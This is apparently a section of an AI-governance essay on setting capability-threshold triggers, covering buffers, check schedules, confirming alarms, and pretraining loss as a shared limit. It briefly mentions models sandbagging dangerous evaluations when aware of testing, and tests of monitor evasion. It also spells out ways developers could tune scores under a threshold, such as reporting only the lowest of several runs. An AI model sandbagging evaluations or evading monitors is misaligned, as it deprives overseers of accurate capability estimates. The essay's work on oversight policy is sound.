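If a missed crossing and a false trigger are equally harmful, the developer should act when the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 50%. If a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful, the developer should act at 1/20, or 5%.

L_M, the loss from a missed crossing, depends on the safeguards as well as on the danger. Suppose applying the safeguards loses 10 units but would prevent 200 units of harm if the model were dangerous. A false trigger then loses 10 units, and a missed crossing loses 190, which is the 200 units of harm minus the 10 saved by not applying the safeguards. Under the rule, the developer acts once the probability of a crossing reaches 10/200, or 5%. If the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm, that probability rises to 10%. Weak safeguards are therefore less worth applying early, although the same danger might justify a halt.

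The next table gives the trigger line for each cost ratio in the invented example, where the threshold is 50 and scores have a standard deviation of 4. These lines apply if the scores are unbiased and we have no other information about the model.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false trigger | Act when q reaches | Trigger line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 50 |
| 3 times | 25% | 47.3 |
| 19 times | 5% | 43.4 |
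| 99 times | 1% | 40.7 |

Nobody can say precisely how bad a catastrophe would be, but the line is not very sensitive to that estimate. Two executives whose estimates differ by a factor of five, 19 and 99, would put the line only 2.7 points apart. They would learn more from measuring the error in their scores than from settling that disagreement.

Taking earlier models into account can move the line much further. With the Kalman filter from the last section, a 5% rule would fire for Team A at Model 3 only if the score were about 53 or higher, because the team expects that model to be far below the threshold. At Model 5, a score of about 45 would be enough. The rule fires for Team A at Model 5, one model early, and for Team B at Model 6, on time.

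#### Guard bands

Factories and testing laboratories have a standard way to handle borderline measurements. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology set it out in 2012 in an international guide, JCGM 106. The guide distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the product's true value must meet, from the acceptance limit, which its measured value must meet. The distance between the two is the guard band.

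Inspectors can put the guard band on either side of the tolerance limit. They can protect the customer by passing a product only if it measures comfortably within tolerance, which is called guarded acceptance, or protect the maker by failing it only if it measures clearly outside, which is called guarded rejection. JCGM 106 illustrates guarded rejection with a speed trap. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has an error of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings above about 107 km/h.

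A developer that presumes a model is dangerous is using guarded acceptance. A common guard band is two standard deviations. In the invented example, that would put the line at 42, and the test would miss a model exactly at the threshold about 2% of the time.

The comparison has limits. A factory that has made thousands of parts knows how much they vary, but a developer has perhaps a dozen earlier models and has to assume more about their variation. A steel rod also stays the same length after inspection, whereas the developer's next model will be better than the one just tested. A guard band covers only measurement error, so an AI policy must also allow for improvement over time.

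### Sizing the buffer

Suppose a developer wants its safeguards ready by the time a model reaches the threshold. Let μ be the drift, Δ the time between checks, t the time needed to prepare the safeguards and s the standard deviation of the error in a score. Then

buffer = μ(Δ + t) + z × s

The first term covers a model that just misses the line at one check. Nobody notices it until the next check, and the safeguards then take a further time t to prepare, while capability keeps rising. The second term is a guard band against noise. With z = 1.645, there is a 5% chance that noise hides a model the check should catch.

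Suppose a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a drift of 14 points a year and an error of 1.2 points, with monthly checks and three months of preparation. Capability rises by 14 × 4/12, or 4.7 points, over the month between checks and the three months of preparation. The margin for error is 1.645 × 1.2, or 2.0 points, so the buffer is about 6.6 points, which is nearly six months of progress. If the threshold were 180, the rule would fire at 173.4, and Claude Fable 5.2, with an ECI of 174, would already have triggered it.

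With this buffer, the safeguards would be ready on average a little over two months before a model needed them. If the checks' errors are independent, the chance that the safeguards are late is under 1% even with the least favourable timing, because an earlier check would probably have fired. If the checks share all their error, the chance can be as high as 5%.

| Change to the example | Buffer | Months of progress |
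| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.6 points | 5.7 |
| Error of 1.9 points | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Checks every two months | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Checks every six months | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Drift of 28 points a year | 11.3 | 4.8 |

Most of the buffer covers the rise in capability during preparation. Cutting preparation from three months to one would shrink the buffer by 2.3 points, more than a perfectly accurate test would. A developer willing to stop work while it prepares also needs a much smaller buffer, since capability doesn't rise in the meantime. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. At 14 points a year, capability rises 1.6 points in six weeks.

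The formula treats progress as steady. If progress also varies by 2 points over a year, as in the earlier Brownian example, it varies by about 1.2 points over four months. Combining that with the error in the score raises the buffer to 7.4 points.

#### Jumps, bias and a faster trend

The buffer would not protect against a bigger jump. Kaplan's article on pacing mentions an internal Anthropic model that scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares this with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model, and notes that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 by about as much. If a jump of 6.9 points fell between two monthly checks, a developer whose model was just below the line at the first check would have one past the threshold at the second, with three months of preparation still to do. A buffer that covered both the jump and the preparation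 would have to be about 12.4 points, or more than ten months of ordinary progress. Few companies would accept that, so the realistic protection against jumps is the ability to restrict access to a new model until the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic may have tested other models between the public one and the internal one, so the gap between their scores may span several checks. One reply to Lifland also argues that the new score is on trend. But the older ECI record includes a step of 6.0 points, so the example is plausible.

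*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes that general capabilities will not jump sharply if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. This is weaker than assuming steady progress. The paper does not assume a limit on how fast capability rises per month, because AI might speed up research. A buffer measured in months needs such a limit, unlike one measured in research inputs.

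Bias is worse than random error because the buffer must grow by the full amount of the bias. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 3 points, the alarm comes 2.6 months later, which uses up the whole average lead. The chance of missing a model at the least favourable check rises from 5% to about 80%. A developer that thinks a 3-point bias is possible should use a buffer of 9.6 points.

The estimate of the drift can also go out of date. If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, a buffer of 6.6 points leaves only two months for checking and preparation instead of four. METR judged overall that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising. If the old pace was 14 points a year, keeping four months across that range requires a buffer of 8 to 16 points. A cautious developer would use the top of the range. Publishing the formula instead of a fixed number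 would let the buffer grow as soon as the estimate of the drift does.

The line also depends on which index the policy names. Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174 on Epoch's scale and 179.4 on Anthropic's, a difference almost as large as the buffer. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the research group, Anthropic built its version from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

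### When to check

A policy can schedule checks by date, by training compute or by gains in capability. The table compares these three schedules using figures from earlier examples, in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year and capability rises by 14 points. In the last column, faster algorithmic progress has doubled the pace.

| Check after | Normal pace | Doubled pace |
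| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 1.2 points gained | 2.3 points gained |
| Four times the raw compute | 15 months, 18 points | 15 months, 35 points |
| Four times the effective compute | 7.6 months, 9 points | 3.8 months, 9 points |
| A gain of 1.2 points | 1 month | Half a month |

Dates are the easiest measure for outsiders to verify, but capability can grow more within a fixed interval when progress speeds up. Raw compute used to look like a good alternative. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the chips and energy that a large training run needs, and roughly predict the model's capability from the size of the run.

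That link has weakened. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Several of the models could have gone unchecked under a schedule based on raw compute. Effective compute corrects for better algorithms, but developers have to estimate it, so a schedule based on it has its own measurement error.

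Checking after a set gain in capability would keep the gain per check constant, but a developer can't know that capability has risen by 1.2 points without testing. It needs a proxy that is easy to track continuously to decide when to run the full tests. Pretraining loss could serve for gains made in pretraining. A sensible schedule would run the full tests whenever the proxy has moved by a set amount, and at least once a month. Developers should also test before they use a model internally, since release may come months later.

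### Confirming an alarm

A developer could require a second high score before it acts. If the two scores' errors are independent, a weak model that reaches the line 5% of the time on a single test would trigger the rule only 0.25% of the time. But a strong model whose true capability is one standard deviation above the line would trigger it 71% of the time, down from 84% with a single test.

| Rule | Weak model fires | Strong model fires |
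| --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 5% | 84% |
| Two passes, independent errors | 0.25% | 71% |
| Two passes, correlation 0.5 | 1.2% | 75% |
| Two passes, correlation 0.92 | 3.4% | 80% |
| Average of two independent scores, higher line | 0.25% | 82% |

Retesting one model on the same 50 tasks, where the correlation is 0.92 as given earlier, removes only about a third of the false alarms. Such a retest confirms very little, so a useful one needs new tasks.

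Averaging two scores catches the strong model more often than requiring both to be above the line, at the same false alarm rate. In the last row, the developer averages the scores and raises the line by a third of a standard deviation, which catches the strong model 82% of the time instead of 71%. The two-pass rule discards information because it treats a score just below the line the same as a very low one. Its advantage is that the developer has to run the second test only if the first score is high.

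Confirmation also takes time. If the developer waits for the next monthly check, the buffer has to grow by another 1.2 points. A two-week retest adds about half a point to the buffer.

#### Provisional safeguards

The delay matters less if some protection starts with the first high score. Shah and colleagues describe restricting a model with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. A developer can impose this restriction quickly and lift it again. Suppose it costs 2 units and prevents 150 of the 200 units of harm, while the full safeguards cost 10 and prevent all 200.

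The restriction is worth imposing when q exceeds 2/150, or 1.3%. Moving from the restriction to full safeguards gives up another 8 units to prevent the loss of another 50, so that step is worth taking only when q exceeds 16%. If full safeguards were the only option, the developer should act at 5%. Having a less burdensome first response therefore lets the developer act earlier and wait longer before imposing full safeguards. In the invented example, the two lines would be at about 41 and 46, and the developer could retest between them.

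This works only if the provisional measures prevent most of the harm. Restricting outside users does little if the model speeds up the developer's own research or is stolen. The equivalent for those dangers would be to delay internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to this. According to Faisal, his plan would have developers wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier-advancing model for AI research.

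#### Standing down

Scores on the virology and kernel tests crossed a threshold, fell back below it and crossed it again. If a policy used the same threshold to start and stop safeguards, they would switch on and off each time the scores crossed it. Engineers avoid this problem in thermostats by having the heating come on at one temperature and go off at a higher one.

The cost rule also gives the lower setting. Suppose that, of the 10 units that full safeguards cost, 7 go to building them and 3 to running them. The 7 units can't be recovered once the safeguards exist, so keeping the safeguards is worthwhile as long as q is above 3/200, or 1.5%, although building them was worthwhile only above 5%. In the invented example, the developer would start the safeguards at a score of 43.4 and drop them only below about 41.3.

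It should apply the lower line to its estimate from all the evidence, not to the latest score alone. Successive models usually improve, so a sudden low score is more likely to be an error than a real decline. A retest on new tasks that contradicts the alarm would be a good reason to stand down, as would better defences that make the capability less dangerous.

### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

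These calculations assume a score that measures the capability of concern. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a very different kind of measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so the two carry the same information. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. On this view, progress in loss is the best guide to surprising new capabilities, no matter how much of the development process AI has automated.

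He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

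If the limit were in that window, the alarm would have to go off early. METR's fit to OpenAI's recent models has loss falling by 0.156 a year, and at that pace OpenAI's models would cross the window in under seven weeks. Allowing four months for checking and preparation would require a buffer of about 0.05, more than twice the width of the window.

Loss has a large statistical advantage because a long text contains far more data than a set of 50 tasks. If a text has a million effectively independent tokens and the loss on a single token has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the mean loss is 0.002. That is equivalent to about five days of progress at the recent pace, compared with 26 days for an error of 1 point on the ECI. But at OpenAI's older, slower pace, 0.002 was equivalent to about 33 days, so loss was no better than the index for much of the period before 2026.

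Testers who measure the raw model also don't have to elicit its best performance. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation and training as loss falls, which would make it easier for them to sandbag on a dangerous task. Measuring the raw model gives them less opportunity to do so.

#### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit.

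Loss does not measure the gains models make in reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's capability index. Faisal and 凤凰网 report these figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

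Three models with almost the same loss differ by up to 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

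According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a low loss is usually good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. Loss can therefore justify firing a trigger, as a successful exploit demonstration can, but it can't clear a model the way a rule-out evaluation can.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, the ECI of models with the same perplexity has risen 52% as fast as the frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for perplexity measured on code, web text and other data. If it held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would cut the drift from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov doubts that it would transfer neatly, especially if companies put all their effort into what the limit didn't restrict.

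Progress could also accumulate during a freeze. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep finding better algorithms that they could not yet use. Someone could steal those ideas, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. If half of a year's 14 points accumulated this way, the resulting 7-point jump would exceed the 6.6-point buffer. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because slower progress now gives more time, though they prefer other ways of slowing down.

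#### Comparing laboratories

Davidmanheim argues that applying the same limit on loss per token to all developers is unfair because they divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,120. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,600, the losses per token are 0.86 and 0.70, and only the second model has reached the window that worries Pachocki.

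The simple remedy is to divide each model's total loss by the same number of tokens. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes such a correction for any token-based model. Davidmanheim acknowledges that people at OpenAI quickly said an adjustment would not be hard, but that they had not proposed a specific one. The companies would also need a common text. Each now uses its own, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one. The third party would have to keep the text secret to prevent it from soon ending up in the training data.

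### A quiet indirect measure or a noisy direct one

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree partly about two kinds of error. A direct test of a dangerous task has a lot of random error. Loss has little, but evaluators have to convert it into an estimate of capability, which adds its own error.

Suppose a direct test has a standard deviation of 4 points, and an indirect measure has a random error of 0.5 points and a conversion error of 3. The indirect measure's total error is √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3.0 points, which is smaller than the error of a single direct test. Averaging two direct tests with independent errors reduces the error to 2.8, slightly less than that of the indirect measure. Repeating the indirect measurement would barely reduce its error, because the conversion error stays at 3. Combining it with one direct test, weighting each by its precision, gives an error of 2.4.

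An indirect measure is most useful when direct tests are few, expensive or saturated. It also tracks change across one company's models well if the conversion error stays about the same from one model to the next. Loss met that condition poorly between GPT-4o and o3, because reinforcement learning was changing the relation between loss and capability. Even as a measure of prediction, loss can rank models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on each model's confidence.

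Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks loss is a better guide for pacing than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If so, loss would be a good basis for scheduling tests, even if it is a poor basis for deciding their outcome.

The two scientists partly agree, since both would use loss data alongside other measures. Pachocki wanted "other measurements" from the start. Kaplan supports sharing loss data and would add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. But each additional measure adds another chance of a false trigger.

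### Tuning a score to the line

Once a threshold is published, developers can try to avoid crossing it without making their models less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a highly capable model that is trained never to produce the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. An auditor would notice that at once, but other cases are harder to judge because a company might have a good reason to start training its models to predict several tokens at a time, or to add data that happens to raise the loss.

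Zach Stein-Perlman, responding to Davidmanheim, thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities that matter. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment. Davidmanheim replies that loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, although a developer could manipulate it fairly easily by sabotaging performance on a particular text.

A developer can manipulate benchmark scores more simply. If a rule misses a model at the threshold 5% of the time, the developer could raise that rate to 23% without falsifying any scores, by quietly running the test five times and reporting only the lowest.

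A policy can make such tuning harder without keeping the threshold secret, by requiring the developer to report every run and letting an outside evaluator choose the tasks. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to try to recover abilities the company may have concealed. Using several thresholds with increasing consequences also helps, because a company that lowers its score by a point then avoids only one step of the response.

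#### Leaving room for judgement

Experts can use evidence that no formula includes, such as a strange incident or a sudden change in how staff work. A rule that ignored such evidence would miss some crossings. But if a company lets its experts overrule an alarm, it has gone back to relying on judgement alone.

One solution is to let experts add alarms but not cancel them. Suppose the formula and the experts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. If either can raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 10% and the chance of a miss falls to 4%. Misses would fall by less in practice, because the experts see the same test scores. The company could cancel an alarm only with a type of evidence it had named beforehand, such as a retest on new tasks.

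Experts should also state their view as a probability rather than in words like "somewhat unlikely". The cost rule uses a probability, and a company that records "30%" on many occasions can later check whether about 30% of those models had crossed the threshold.

#### When the bias is larger than the noise

A more serious objection is that the calculation is falsely precise. Random error in the ECI example is 1.2 points, while weak elicitation could lower the score by 3 points or 10. A developer that carefully allows for the random error may feel safer than it is.

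That is a good reason to give bias its own line in the formula, where outsiders can dispute it. A developer can estimate part of the bias by giving a separate team a few weeks to improve on the official score. If the team gains 4 points, the allowance for bias should be at least 4 points. If nobody can put a credible limit on the bias, no buffer is defensible, and the developer should base its decision on safeguards that work whatever the model can do.

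### What to publish in advance

Most of the choices in this section involve no trade secrets. The entries below, for an invented policy on the ECI, would let an outsider work out whether a given score should trigger the rule.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Measure | Epoch's public index, with the version named |
| Capability threshold | 180 |
| Accepted chance that noise hides a model from the check meant to catch it | 5% |
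| Drift | 14 points a year, re-estimated every three months |
| Random error | 1.2 points |
| Allowance for bias | 3 points |
| Schedule | Monthly, and before internal use of any new model |
| Preparation time | 3 months, starting at the first alarm |
| Trigger line | 170.4 |
| First response | Access for vetted users only |
| Confirmation | Retest on new tasks within two weeks, averaging both scores |
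| Standing down | Estimated probability of a crossing below 1.5% |

The policy should also specify who can change these entries and how much notice they must give, because a threshold is a weak commitment if the developer can raise it the week before a test.

Some of the evidence will have to stay private. METR's assessment of Anthropic used a workable compromise. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Companies can also report on their own development without revealing their methods. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents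 and how it divides its computing power.

The test tasks, by contrast, must stay secret, because publishing them would spoil them. A developer can still publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task files before testing, to prove later that it did not swap them after seeing the results. The fingerprint is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files.
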